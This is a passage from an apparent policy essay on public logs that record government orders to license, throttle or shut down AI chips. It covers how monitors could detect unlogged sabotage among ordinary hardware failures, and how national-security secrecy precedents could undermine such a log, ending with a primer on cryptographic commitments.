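or about 1 in 1,150. That would justify questions, but it isn't proof. A monitor that tried 50 different ways of grouping the owners would have roughly a 4 percent chance of finding a pattern this unlikely by luck. The log also doesn't record who an owner's customers are, so a journalist or researcher would have to supply that information.

Monitors need testing too, since Cloudflare overlooked the false Fina certificates for its own address for a year and a half. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes how engineers at Meta deliberately caused about 1,500 failures to test a diagnostic tool. An authorizer could similarly log a few harmless orders against volunteers' chips, without telling the monitors, and measure how long they take to raise the alarm.

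### Who watches and who pays

| Watcher | What they can read | What they can learn about the machines | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip owners | All public entries, plus their own chip lists | Everything their own hardware reports | The owner |
| Cloud customers | All public entries | Whether their own jobs stop or slow down | The customer |
| Rival states | All public entries | What satellites, intercepted messages and informants reveal | Intelligence budgets |
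| Journalists | All public entries | What sources in companies and agencies tell them | News organizations and donors |
| Auditors | All public entries, plus case files if the law allows | What they find on site visits and in sample chips | A levy on licenses |

Chip owners have the best access and the strongest motive for monitoring. But a small firm may have no one to do it, and a firm that fears losing its next renewal may not report what it finds. Cloud customers usually don't know which physical chips they are renting. Their contracts could require the cloud provider to reveal the relevant part of its Merkle tree, so that customers can check whether a refusal covers the chips they use.

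Rival states would watch the log without being asked, but others would discount their accusations, and a state might keep a discovery secret to protect an informant. Auditors are more credible if neither the owner nor the authorizer chooses them or pays them directly. A levy of $10 per chip per year on owners would raise $10 million a year from a million chips to fund the audits. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), puts the price of an Nvidia H100 at $30,000, so the annual levy would be about 0.03 percent of the chip's price.

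### Matching an outage to an entry

Nobody appears to have published a procedure for comparing chip outages with a log. The one below adapts the steps Baker and colleagues suggest for inspectors who find ambiguous evidence of a treaty violation. Those steps begin with a request for clarification and move on to more intensive and intrusive investigation. The time limits are only examples.

1. The owner restarts the affected chips, which clears many ordinary faults.
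2. A monitor sends a fresh nonce to each chip that is still down. The chip returns a signed diagnostic report containing the nonce, the chip's identity, its remaining license allowance, the last order it accepted, the rules in force and any error codes.
3. The owner files an outage report in the log, with the number of chips and a hash of the diagnostics, and sends the diagnostics privately to the monitor.
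4. The monitor looks for an entry that covers those chips. If there is one, the remaining question is whether the action was lawful.
5. If there is none, the authorizer and the chip maker each have 24 hours to log a signed statement saying whether they issued, refused or withheld anything affecting those chips.
6. The authorizer also issues a test license lasting one week. If the chips start working again, the hardware was sound and a missing license had stopped them.
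7. If the outage is still unexplained, an independent inspector examines the chips and the authorizer's signing records, and publishes a finding within ten days of the owner's report.

In the hypothetical case, the diagnostics would show a remaining allowance of zero. The agency could still blame its database, but an official can sign a single batch of licenses by hand, so a five-week repair would not excuse refusing a test license. Either the chips would be running again within days or the refusal would be on record well before the election. The signed statement in step 5 also commits the agency to a specific claim, which an inspector can disprove.

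A test license would not revive a chip whose fuses somebody had blown remotely, so the inspector would have to open the chip and work out what triggered the fuses.

### False reports and unreliable diagnostics

An owner might botch an upgrade and blame the authorizer, or file dozens of false reports to overwhelm the monitor. It could also sell 500 chips to a smuggler and claim a secret order destroyed them. The inspector therefore has to see the hardware, and missing chips should count against the owner. Charging owners for the inspection when they lie would discourage false reports, but extending the charge to honest mistakes would discourage small firms from reporting at all.

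A signature on a diagnostic report shows which chip produced it, but not whether the readings are true or what caused them. An owner can cut the power or block the cooling, then submit a genuine report of the resulting fault. Ansari warns that the performance counters in current chips are weak evidence because engineers built them for debugging and firmware can access them. The chip maker signs that firmware, so the maker could also help the authorizer by making a chip report a memory error when its license had actually run out.

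The part of the chip that produces the report may fail. Baker and colleagues note that Nvidia's GPUs have no separate security module and rely on a more general component, the GPU System Processor. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (2025) analyzed two and a half years of error data from Delta, a large AI system, and found that this processor was the GPUs' most vulnerable hardware component. If it also had to sign the diagnostics, a fault in it could stop a chip and prevent a signed report of the cause.

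Chips could reduce this problem by signing a short report every hour while they are healthy, so a dead chip would leave a recent record of its license and rules. Sending these reports to several parties at once would help. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes a South Korean cluster of 504 GPUs where five organizations, including Nvidia's Korean office, shared one monitoring system and together diagnosed a storage bottleneck that appeared only when about 60 machines ran at once. If each organization kept its own copy of the readings, no single one could rewrite them unnoticed after a dispute began.

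### Telling sabotage from ordinary failure

Large clusters fail so often that a saboteur could hide among the faults. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 GPUs, the run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). For a cluster of 100,000 chips, the same rate would mean

(419 ÷ 54) × (100,000 ÷ 16,384) ≈ 47 interruptions a day

If failures are independent, the daily count typically strays from its average of 47 by about 7, the standard deviation, which is the square root of 47. If an authorizer secretly disables 100 chips in one day and each causes an interruption, the count rises to about 147. That is more than 14 standard deviations above average, too far to be explained by chance.

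Spreading the same sabotage over a month hides it much better. The cluster would normally have about 1,420 interruptions in 30 days, with a standard deviation of 38, so another 100 would be roughly 2.7 standard deviations above normal. Chance alone would produce an excess that large in about one month in 250. For a single cluster that is fairly strong evidence, but a monitor watching 200 similar clusters would get about ten false alarms a year at that threshold.

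Failures tend to cluster on particular machines, but the calculation assumes they are independent. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions to seven servers, and in Lablup's cluster 3 of the 63 machines accounted for more than half of the times operators took a machine out of use. If every faulty machine caused five interruptions, the monthly standard deviation would rise to 84, and the extra 100 would be only 1.2 standard deviations above normal. But the clustering also gives investigators a clue, because 100 healthy machines failing once each looks different from a few bad machines failing repeatedly.

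It also assumes that each chip failure causes one interruption. In the Llama 3 run, GPU problems caused only 58.7 percent of the unexpected interruptions, and the rest had causes such as software bugs and network faults. An order that disabled 100 chips in the same training run simultaneously would also interrupt it only once. Monitors should therefore count dead chips instead of interruptions.

They should also leave out chips that recover after a restart, since a disabled chip would not. *Leto* (2026) cites data showing that restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7 percent of failures across 19 large training jobs at ByteDance and 73 percent in a study of 256 GPUs. If the higher figure held for the 100,000-chip cluster, only about 13 failures a day would remain, and the 100 disabled chips would raise the monthly total to about five standard deviations above average instead of 2.7.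 At ByteDance's rate, the total would be only slightly more unusual, at about 3.0 standard deviations.

Newer data give quite different baselines:

| Source | What it reports | Failures a day at 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | 419 interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 GPUs | 47 |
| Salpekar and colleagues, training on about 32,000 GPUs | 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day | 29, with eight GPUs per server |
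| Salpekar and colleagues, estimate for 100,000 GPUs | One failure every 18 minutes | 80 |
| Lablup | 17 failures in 55 days on 504 GPUs | 61 |

The gap between 29 and 80 failures a day is about 1,500 a month, 15 times the number of chips the saboteur disabled. An industry average is therefore useless for finding sabotage on this scale, and a monitor needs the cluster's own failure history.

It also needs a fixed definition of failure. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports that a ByteDance system detected 44,184 failures in three months on 9,600 GPUs, while training ran 97 percent of the time. That is about five seconds of lost time per failure, so most of the failures cannot have stopped the run. They may have been minor faults, or the count may include failures from other jobs.

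### Why throttling is harder to detect

An owner can easily notice and report a disabled chip, but a throttled chip keeps working, so its owner may not notice. *Guard* (Liu, Patni and colleagues, 2026) describes machines that pass standard health checks but slow down real work, which Amazon's engineers call grey nodes. The checks mostly test whether a machine works correctly, not whether it stays fast for weeks.

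Many ordinary faults have the same effect as throttling. When a GPU at Amazon warmed from 50°C to 77°C, its clock speed fell 28 percent, from 1.93 to 1.38 gigahertz. Some machines drew 10 to 15 percent less power than the cluster average and did less work, though their clock speeds looked normal. When a network adapter failed, software rerouted the traffic without raising an alarm, and each training step took about 0.3 seconds longer.

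Throttling can also be too brief for monitoring to detect. *EROICA* (2025) describes a job on 2,560 GPUs that took nine seconds per step instead of five. Part of the cause was throttling in bursts of ten milliseconds or less, which did not trigger Nvidia's alerts. The cluster's own monitoring, which mostly took readings a minute apart, missed them too. The slow chips differed from one measurement to the next but were concentrated in certain racks. This suggested a bad batch of hardware, but a saboteur who targeted chips from one batch would leave the same pattern.

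An owner who suspects sabotage also has to rule out very common innocent causes of slowdowns. Lablup cites a study of clusters with more than 10,000 GPUs, in which slow machines affected 59 percent of large jobs and delayed them by 35 percent on average. In Meta's run, midday heat changed the speed by 1 to 2 percent. A throttle that small would be almost impossible to detect, but it would add only about two days to a 100-day training run.

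Larger cuts are easier to find in a well-run cluster. Amazon's monitoring system reduced the variation in step time between runs from 20 percent to 1 percent. A 10 percent throttle could have gone unnoticed before that reduction but would be noticeable after it. Engineers can also look for inconsistent readings, such as a chip at 50°C running at the speed expected at 77°C. If a chip stays slow after they move it to another machine, the cause is probably in the chip or its firmware. Network congestion probably doesn't explain a slowdown that lasts weeks, since *MCCL* (2026) cites an average duration of 72 minutes.

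### How slowly causes come to light

Engineers can often find the machine at fault much faster than they can explain the fault. The tool that Salpekar and colleagues tested analyzes a stalled job in less than five seconds, and it identified the right server in 97.8 percent of the tests. But when chips silently corrupted data, finding the root cause took several hours to several days. *EROICA* describes a job on only eight GPUs that slowed from 22 to 26 seconds per step. Twenty engineers took a month to trace the slowdown to a change in the customer's own code.

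Outsiders have even less information, as a series of American outages in November 2026 showed. The Associated Press report *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) lists the main ones. Microsoft's email and office services failed on November 11. Two days later, a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration halted flights nationwide for more than four hours. JPMorgan Chase and United Airlines had problems on November 16, as did Apple, Marriott and the National Security Agency the next day. The government and the companies said there was no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them.

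By November 29, the public still had little more than the operators' short explanations. Microsoft blamed a "latent defect" in a network fix it had begun installing in the summer, but had not said what the fix was for. The NSA said its network had gone offline during scheduled maintenance. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said some systems had failed to restart after urgent security patching. Both accounts could be true, but outsiders had no way to check.

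If an agency had secretly cut off a company's chips that week and blamed a failed update, the excuse would have surprised few people. An inquiry with a ten-day deadline should therefore not depend on finding the technical cause. The inspector can instead ask the authorizer whether it signed, refused or withheld anything, and a properly run agency can answer from its records within hours. If the cause is still unknown, the inspector should record the outage as unexplained, so that monitors can see whether such outages keep happening to the same owner.

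### Power, network records and whistleblowers

Baker and colleagues examine ways to check whether a state or company is using its AI chips as it claims. Several of these methods would also help to check an authorizer. Electricity meters can confirm when a cluster stopped. If each chip draws 700 watts, shutting down the 40,000 chips in the hypothetical case cuts demand by 28 megawatts, which would show in the power company's records. Losing 100 chips out of 100,000 would reduce power use by only 0.1 percent. Meta found that normal pauses in training can change a data center's power use by tens of megawatts, so only meters on individual servers could reveal such a small loss, and their readings would not identify the cause.

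Ansari notes that cloud providers already record chip-hours, power draw and network use for billing and other business purposes. These records are useful because they predate any dispute and because customers hold copies of their own bills. They don't cover companies that run their own chips.

Network records can provide stronger evidence. A *network tap*, a device that copies passing traffic, could record every message that enters or leaves the part of the chip that handles licenses. If it captured an unlogged order with a valid signature, this would prove that someone had secretly used the authorizer's key. If a license were withheld, the tap would record only that a request went out and no answer came back. It would capture nothing if a saboteur had built a timer into the chip at the factory.

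Baker and colleagues also suggest a licensing arrangement in which an outside party would see every license but could not refuse one. The state that owns the chips would set aside a few of them to approve license requests, and the outside party would monitor all communication with those chips. Sabotaging them would still cut off the other chips, so the state would need spares in secure places. This arrangement suits a treaty between rivals, but it would not protect a company from its own government, which would control the approving chips.

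People may reveal unlogged actions that instruments miss. In the same Associated Press report, a person without permission to speak by name confirmed a cyberattack on an unclassified CIA system. Officials and chip-company employees who know about an unlogged shutdown could also talk to reporters, but an authorizer that suspects a leak may watch their phones and computers. Baker and colleagues propose that all relevant employees make regular visits of equal length to an office secured by the outside inspectors, so that nobody can tell which of them reported something.

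Rewards could encourage people to report unlogged actions. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the fines their information helps to collect, and awarded about $600 million in 2023. A secret chip shutdown might not lead to any fine, so the law would have to set a fixed reward. Baker and colleagues suggest discouraging false allegations by paying only when investigators can confirm the claim independently.

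Whistleblowing works best when many people know about the violation. In the hypothetical case, one official dropped one company from a list, and perhaps nobody else knew. Requiring two officials from different offices to approve every batch of renewals, including the list of owners left out, would create at least one more potential witness. But Baker and colleagues expect AI to reduce the number of people involved in developing and running AI systems, and an agency that automated its renewals would similarly have fewer employees who could notice a missing name.

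## Why governments would demand secrecy in a crisis

Owners and monitors can expose an unlawful shutdown only if the government lets them read the log and talk about what they find. In a crisis, officials would ask for exceptions. Some of their reasons are good, and if the log made no allowance for them, the government would probably suspend it in the first emergency.

### What publication could harm

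The most urgent reason is surprise. Suppose investigators learn that a company is about to hand a powerful AI model to a foreign army, and they want to disable its cluster first. A model with a trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, takes up about 2 terabytes at two bytes each. Over a 10-gigabit connection, copying it takes

(2 × 10¹² bytes × 8 bits) ÷ 10¹⁰ bits a second = 1,600 seconds

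or about 27 minutes. If the order appears in the log half an hour before it reaches the chips, the company can save the model elsewhere.

Newer logs publish an entry within a minute, so the authorizer could log an order and deliver it almost immediately. The owner would have no time to copy the model, but could run a program that watches the log and cuts the network connection as soon as the company's name appears, so that the order never arrives. Disconnecting doesn't help an owner whose chips need continual licenses. But if the agency has to log a refusal five days before those licenses end, the owner has five days to move the model.

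Officials would need to keep the action, scope and time fields secret until the action takes effect, or for a few days longer if they plan to act against several sites in turn. Even an entry with those fields blank might alarm an owner who had reason to expect one.

Military and laboratory clusters need secrecy for much longer. A rival state that knew when a defense ministry's chips would stop, and how many, would know when the ministry was weakest. Routine renewals could also reveal that a cluster exists and is growing, so ordinary entries need secrecy as well as shutdown entries. The need lasts as long as the cluster does, perhaps five years or more, but it mainly concerns the scope field. Secrecy is less useful for the biggest sites, because a foreign intelligence service has probably already found them from their size and power use. It better protects small sites and details such as how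 many chips still work.

A third danger is that an entry reveals a flaw or an intelligence source. If an agency shuts down a cluster because attackers have found a way into its software, publishing the details would help attackers break into similar clusters. The need for secrecy about a flaw ends when engineers have fixed it or it is widely known, but an informant may need protection for life. The reason field can reveal either one, and the time field can also expose a source. If an agency refuses a company's renewal the morning after a meeting of five people, the company will wonder which of the five talked. A broad category such as "suspected smuggling" is often safe to publish even when the explanation and the exact hour are not.

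Governments may also fear retaliation. A foreign government might tolerate a quiet shutdown of a company based in its country but feel obliged to respond to a public one. If several states share control of the chips, the authorizer field would show which of them had signed, and a small state might refuse to sign if that exposed it to economic punishment. Talks to settle such a dispute could take weeks or months, and officials would want to hide the authorizer, the legal basis and the reason in the meantime.

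Preventing panic is a weaker reason for secrecy. Customers might abandon a cloud provider if they read that the government had throttled it over a security breach, and hospitals that could not move quickly would suffer most. But such alarm usually passes in days, and an outage may frighten customers more if nobody explains it. This reason is also the easiest to abuse, because almost any wrongful shutdown would anger the public if people found out. An exemption for entries that might cause alarm would therefore let governments hide the acts the log is meant to expose.

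### What the owner already knows

If a government remotely stops an owner's 40,000 chips, the owner will notice within minutes. After that, secrecy can't keep the shutdown a surprise to the owner, and mainly hides from others what was done, who did it and why. These others may include a foreign intelligence service or the owner's accomplices at another site, but they also include customers, judges, legislators and reporters. Officials who want to keep the log entry hidden after the chips have stopped should therefore have to give a reason other than surprising the owner.

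Anthropic received a private letter from the US government about two of its AI models at 5:21 p.m. on June 12, 2026, and announced it the same day. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the government ordered it to suspend access by all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, and gave no specific details of the security concern. The company could not reliably separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched off both models for everyone.

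The government did not publish the order, its reason or its legal basis, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026). Reuters saw a copy and described it on June 15 in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (Freifeld, 2026). In the letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick warned that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models. Some observers speculated that the government was singling out Anthropic, which it had already put on a national security blacklist, but this was hard to check without a published explanation.

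The restrictions lasted 18 days. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reported on June 30 that the Commerce Department had lifted them after a review, though S&P Global (2026) describes the change as a partial reversal. Anthropic switched off the models itself and no chip lost any capability, so the letter was not strictly a governance action. But the case suggests that a log entry could mislead if it only repeated the government's wording. Such an entry would have recorded a restriction on foreigners, when in practice every customer lost access. The action field should therefore state the effect on users as well as the legal command.

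An owner may not notice slight throttling, however. An intelligence service might slow a hostile state's chips by 1 or 2 percent, which is within the range of ordinary variation. This sabotage works only while nobody suspects it, so the service would want no log entry while the throttling continued. An official could use the same power to hold back a domestic rival. A slowdown this small barely delays a training run, so a government would lose little by giving up the ability to do it unlogged.

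An owner may also notice that chips have stopped working but not know that somebody ordered the shutdown. Police might want a smuggler to think his chips had broken so that he would lead them to his supplier, and they would need secrecy until they made the arrests. But this requires a false explanation as well as silence, the same kind of lie the agency told in the hypothetical case. A law could let officials delay an explanation but forbid them to publish a false one.

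### Export licenses and private letters

American law already keeps most decisions about chip exports confidential. Under the U.S. Code's *§ 4820. Enforcement*, officials must withhold license applications, licenses, licensing decisions and evidence from investigations. The law sets no date for release, and the Secretary of Commerce can publish the information only after finding that release is in the national interest. One likely purpose is to protect exporters, whose applications may name their customers and describe their products.

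The law does let the chairman of a committee with jurisdiction demand the information, as can its ranking minority member, the senior member from the minority party. The committee cannot publish material that a company submitted in confidence unless the full committee decides that secrecy is contrary to the national interest. On July 23, 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren invoked a statutory power, apparently this one, to demand information about the enforcement of chip export controls, according to a letter on the Senate Banking Committee's website (2026).

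If Congress put operating licenses under the same law, the confidentiality rule would probably apply to them. Publishing a refusal would then be illegal without the approval of the Secretary, who might have ordered the refusal. A law creating a public log would therefore need an explicit exception to the rule.

The government can also restrict exports without publishing a rule. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security can tell a single company of a new license requirement "individually by specific notice" instead of announcing it in the government's official journal. Lawyers call these unpublished notices *"is informed" letters*. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler (2022) wrote that the bureau rarely used them. A year later, Export Compliance Daily (2023) quoted a lawyer who was seeing "more and more" of them and complained of unequal treatment.

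On August 26, 2022, the U.S. government told Nvidia that, effective immediately, it needed a license to export its A100 and forthcoming H100 chips to China and Russia, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Export Rules May Cost Nvidia $400 Million* (2022). The public found out within a week because Nvidia warned investors in a securities filing that it could lose up to $400 million in sales, as McGregor (2022) reported in *U.S. ban on Nvidia and AMD A.I. chip sales*.

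The same thing happened in 2025. The government told Nvidia on April 9 that it needed a license to sell its H20 chip to China, and on April 14 that the requirement would last indefinitely. Nvidia disclosed both messages on April 15, according to Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*. Data Center Dynamics notes that some press reports earlier that week had claimed the administration had decided against further restrictions. Those reports were wrong, but outsiders had no official document to check them against until Nvidia's disclosure, six days after the government's first message. Nvidia (2025) later put the charge at $4.5 billion rather than $5.5 billion.

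In both years, disclosure depended on the recipient. Listed companies must tell their investors about important losses, and Nvidia's losses were very large. A private company that lost a small cluster would have no such duty, and it might prefer to stay silent if it needed another license from the same officials.

The letters also receive less scrutiny than ordinary license decisions. The Departments of State, Defense and Energy review export license applications, but Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told a House committee that the June 2026 letter to Anthropic did not need their formal approval. According to S&P Global, Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that officials were increasingly making policy through private letters to individual companies instead of rules that apply equally to everyone. A log of these letters would at least let a monitor count them by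 company and see whether competitors had received the same treatment.

### Orders that silence the recipient

Nvidia and Anthropic were free to talk about their letters, but companies that receive a *national security letter* are often forbidden to discuss it. The FBI uses these letters to demand customer records from businesses such as phone companies, internet providers and banks without a judge's approval. A senior FBI official can attach a nondisclosure order by certifying that disclosure might endanger national security or someone's safety, or interfere with an investigation or diplomatic relations. Officials would give similar reasons for hiding a chip shutdown.

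A nondisclosure order can last more than a decade. Nicholas Merrill, who ran a small internet company in New York, received a national security letter in 2004 and could not reveal its full contents until late 2015. That year the USA FREEDOM Act gave recipients more protection. If a recipient asks for judicial review, the government has 30 days to ask a court to enforce the nondisclosure order. The FBI also adopted procedures that end the order when the investigation closes or three years after it opens, unless the FBI finds that secrecy is still needed.

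Companies may publish the number of letters they receive only in broad ranges, such as 0 to 499. For a company that receives thousands, a range shows the rough scale. The same rule would make a log of chip shutdowns useless, because "0 to 499 refusals" could mean that nothing had happened or that the agency had cut off an opposition party's only supplier.

A government can restrict information without directly forbidding anyone to speak. On November 20, 2026, shortly before Democrats were due to take control of both houses of Congress, President Trump used an executive order to tell federal contractors and subcontractors to notify the White House before sharing information, according to *Trump makes late-day move seen as ploy to kneecap Dems' looming probes* (Raw Story, 2026). The order states that "certain congressional leaders" plan to seek confidential information exchanged between agencies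 and contractors (Zimmermann, *Trump signs order protecting executive information from Congress*, 2026). *Congressional Oversight, Federal Contractors, and the Specter of an Executive Order* (Ahdout, 2026) warns that the order may force contractors to risk contempt of Congress by refusing its requests.

Many large cloud and chip companies have federal contracts. If one of them operated a chip log or discovered an unlogged shutdown, a similar order could alert the White House before a congressional committee saw the evidence. The company would then have to weigh a possible penalty from Congress against the loss of its contracts.

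### Secret plans for shutting down networks

Governments sometimes keep secret both the decision to shut down a network and the procedure for doing so. After terrorists bombed London's transport system in 2005, American officials developed Standard Operating Procedure 303, or SOP 303, for shutting down wireless networks when somebody might use a phone to set off a bomb. State homeland security advisers or federal officials decide to cut service. A federal coordinating center then asks a fixed series of questions to determine whether the shutdown is necessary, and notifies the phone companies.

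The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, asked for the full text of SOP 303 in July 2012. Its interest followed a shutdown the previous summer, when San Francisco's regional rail operator cut all cellular service in four stations for three hours to stop a protest. That decision was local, and EPIC's account does not tie it to SOP 303, but it showed that officials would use such a power against demonstrators.

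The Department of Homeland Security first replied that it could find no such document. After an appeal it found SOP 303 but blacked out nearly all of it. EPIC sued in February 2013 and won that November. In February 2015, the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit overturned that decision (*Electronic Privacy Information Center v. United States Department of Homeland Security*, 2015). The department had argued that people with bad intentions could learn how it verified officials, impersonate those officials, and stop a shutdown or turn the network back on. The court accepted this and held that the government did not have to identify the individuals whom disclosure would endanger. The Justice Department's summary of the ruling, *Elec. Privacy Info. Center v. DHS* (2015), notes that the danger could be to "numerous albeit unspecified individuals".

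The department had to give the trial judge a complete copy to read in private, and in July 2015 it released a version with some additional text. The Supreme Court refused to hear the case in January 2016, three and a half years after the request and nearly ten years after officials approved the procedure.

The impersonation argument makes sense for a system that depends on phone calls and questions. It is much weaker for chips that check digital signatures, because an impostor who has read the whole procedure still lacks the key. Publishing the names of the officials who approve each order is riskier than publishing the procedure, since an attacker could threaten or bribe them. The broad reading of the law in the SOP 303 case would still help a government withhold its rules for shutting down chips, because almost any AI cluster could affect somebody's safety and the government would not have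 to identify who was at risk.

*Presidential emergency action documents* are even more secret. They are executive orders, proclamations and messages to Congress that officials draft for a president to sign in an emergency. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, traces them to the Eisenhower administration's planning for nuclear war. Officials classify them as secret, and none has been leaked or declassified. As far as the Brennan Center knows, no president has used one.

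The George W. Bush Presidential Library gave the Brennan Center more than 500 pages from reviews of the documents but withheld another 6,000 as classified. According to Hot Air's *Documents shed light on secret U.S. plans for apocalyptic scenarios* (2022), which reproduces a New York Times report, the released pages show that officials were partly concerned with a law that lets the president take over or shut down communications networks in wartime. Administrations of both parties have kept the documents themselves from Congress. It would be natural for a government with remote control over AI chips to prepare a similar order for them. Legislators could not object to the order in advance if they had never seen it, and the public might not see it until after the chips had been shut down.

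### How secrecy orders would defeat a log

A legislature that wanted to protect national security might exempt a whole class of actions from the log. The chips would then have to accept exempt orders without an inclusion proof. But a chip can't verify that an order really concerns national security and can only check for a label that the authorizer attaches. Anyone with the authorizer's key could put that label on an order against a newspaper's supplier, and the chips would accept it. The exemption would also weaken the evidence from unexplained outages. An authorizer's signature on an unlogged order would otherwise prove misconduct, but the agency could now reply that the order was exempt and that it cannot discuss it.

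Officials might instead order the log operator to record a false cause, such as a database fault. The log's proofs cannot detect that the stated cause is false. If readers later discovered the deception, they would have reason to doubt every other entry that reported a fault. Leaving the reason field blank does less damage because readers know that the reason is being withheld.

Silencing the owners and monitors would do the most harm when an action is missing from the log. A foreign newspaper can still report a logged action, whatever the owner's government forbids. But if the action isn't logged, the owner may be the only outsider who knows that the chips have stopped, and a gag would prevent it from filing an outage report. Some internet companies have tried to get around gags with a *warrant canary*, a regular statement that they have received no secret orders, which they stop publishing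 when they receive one. An owner could do the same, but a government could treat the missing statement as a forbidden disclosure. If an employee simply forgot to publish the statement, customers might also wrongly conclude that there had been a secret shutdown.

A government could also suspend the whole log during an emergency. The public would notice because new tree heads would stop appearing. If the chips accept only logged orders, no new throttling or disabling order can take effect during the suspension. If they also need a recent tree head to renew their licenses automatically, they will all stop within a week. To avoid that, the government would demand an override, and designers might program the chips to run without the log after a certain period, much as Chrome does when its list of approved logs is too old. An official could then suspend the log to trigger that exception.

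Even a short suspension of the log can hide a refusal to renew. If the log closed from October 1 to 14, it would contain no record of a renewal request that was made on October 2 and never answered. When the log reopened, its consistency proofs would still succeed, because nobody had altered the older entries. The law would have to require the operator to publish everything from those two weeks, and owners would need another place to file their requests in the meantime.

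A second, secret channel would be the hardest to discover. An exempt class appears in the text of a law, and anyone who checks the log can see a suspension, but a secret channel would leave the public log looking complete and accurate. Serial numbers would not reveal it either, because a second key would have its own sequence. If the chip maker had built in a hidden key, the government could prepare orders for it years in advance, as with presidential emergency action documents.

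### Narrow exemptions and who decides

The American examples differ most in who controls the secrecy and whether anything forces it to end:

| Instrument | Who decides | When secrecy ends | Who outside the agency can see the material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export-license confidentiality | Secretary of Commerce | No fixed date | Congressional committees on request |
| "Is informed" letter | Commerce Department | No fixed date | The recipient, who may publish it |
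| Nondisclosure order with a national security letter | FBI, then a court if the recipient objects | When the investigation closes or after three years, unless the FBI extends it | The recipient and its lawyer |
| SOP 303 | Department of Homeland Security, subject to the courts | No fixed date | A judge, in private; the public sees a redacted version |
| Presidential emergency action documents | The executive branch | No fixed date | Nobody in Congress, as far as is known |

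The rules for national security letters come closest to a narrow exemption, because they include a review date and allow recipients to go to a judge. But a judge considers the order only if the recipient objects, and a small company that depends on the agency for its next license may be afraid to object. A chip log would protect owners better if secrecy ended automatically unless the authorizer persuaded a judge to extend it.

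A judge can't approve an order that must take effect in ten minutes. The authorizer could therefore hide specific fields with only its own signature for up to three days after the action took effect. It would need a court's permission to hide them for longer. In the hypothetical case, where the chips stopped on October 7, the three days would have ended on October 10, more than two weeks before the election. An exemption that lasted until the agency decided that disclosure was in the national interest could have continued long after the vote.

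The decision should also depend on whom the secrecy protects. A private company should be free to reveal a field that is hidden to conceal the size of its cluster. If the field is hidden to protect an informant, the company should not be able to open it, but the agency should not be the only judge of the danger. The SOP 303 ruling suggests that courts may defer heavily to officials who warn of a threat to life. Access for senior legislators from the opposition party, which export law already provides for license information, would be a check that doesn't depend on the courts or the governing party.

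Some fields of a log entry would need no secrecy exemption once the chips have stopped. The public could learn that an action took place, which key authorized it and when an outside body will review it, without learning a cluster's location or an informant's name. If the exact time would expose a source, the log could give only the week. Cryptographic techniques can hide the remaining fields while ensuring that the authorizer can't change them later without detection. The law would still have to forbid officials from omitting the entry, and that rule would matter most when they claimed that even its existence was secret.

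## Sealed entries and delayed publication

Some officials will want to hide a shutdown entirely, not just its details. *Deep Secrecy* (Pozen, 2010) calls a secret *deep* when a small group of officials hides even its existence, and *shallow* when the public knows that officials are withholding something. A sealed entry keeps the secret shallow, so reporters and legislators know there is something to ask about even while the target or the reason stays hidden.

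Researchers designed the main systems of this kind for police surveillance, or for giving police access to data that encryption or anonymity would otherwise protect. Nobody appears to have adapted them to chips, but most of their methods would work there too.

### Forgotten seals and the cover sheet

American police can demand emails and other customer data from technology companies under the Electronic Communications Privacy Act. A judge who approves a demand often *seals* the order, which hides it from the public for a time, and may forbid the company from telling the customer. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) reports that Google alone received 27,850 requests from US law enforcement in 2016, covering 57,392 accounts.

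Stephen Smith, a federal magistrate judge who ruled on these requests, found that many temporary seals become permanent because the courts forget about them. A woman who wants to know whether the police read her email must learn that a sealed order exists, find the courthouse that holds it, confirm that the seal has expired and request the document. She can't appeal an order she has never heard of, and her email provider usually finds it cheaper to comply than to fight. Judges therefore get almost no guidance from higher courts on when to approve such orders.

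Smith proposed a public cover sheet for every sealed order, stating the kind of data, the suspected crime, the length of the seal and the reason for it. The public could count the orders and ask for each document when its seal ran out. A chip log could use cover sheets without cryptography, but a cover sheet doesn't prove that the document behind it is still the original. A careful criminal could also read the sheets for signs of an investigation. Cryptography can help with both problems.

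### Four cryptographic tools

A *commitment* fixes a piece of information without revealing it. *Can the Government Compel Decryption?* (2022) compares it to a locked box with a message inside. Nobody can read the message or change it, and whoever has the key can later open the box in front of others. The simplest kind uses a hash:

*c* = SHA-256(*order* ‖ *r*)

where *r* is a random string of 256 bits. For example, an agency could publish *c* in March and reveal the order and *r* in May, and anyone could hash them to confirm that the agency had not changed the order in between. Without *r*, a reader who knew the names of 200 licensed owners could write out 200 versions of the order, hash each one and see which matched.

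A hash commitment could in theory give way to enough computing power. A *Pedersen commitment* cannot reveal its contents to anyone, however powerful their computer:

*C* = *pG* + *rH*

Here *p* is the secret number, *r* is random, and *G* and *H* are public points on an elliptic curve, a mathematical object whose points can be added together. For every possible *p* there is some *r* that produces the same *C*, so *C* alone gives no information about *p*. But anyone who discovered how *G* and *H* are related could open the commitment to a different number, and a large quantum computer could discover this. Pedersen commitments therefore suit a secret that must stay hidden for longer than an informant lives. If the main danger to a log is a dishonest authorizer, hash commitments are more suitable.

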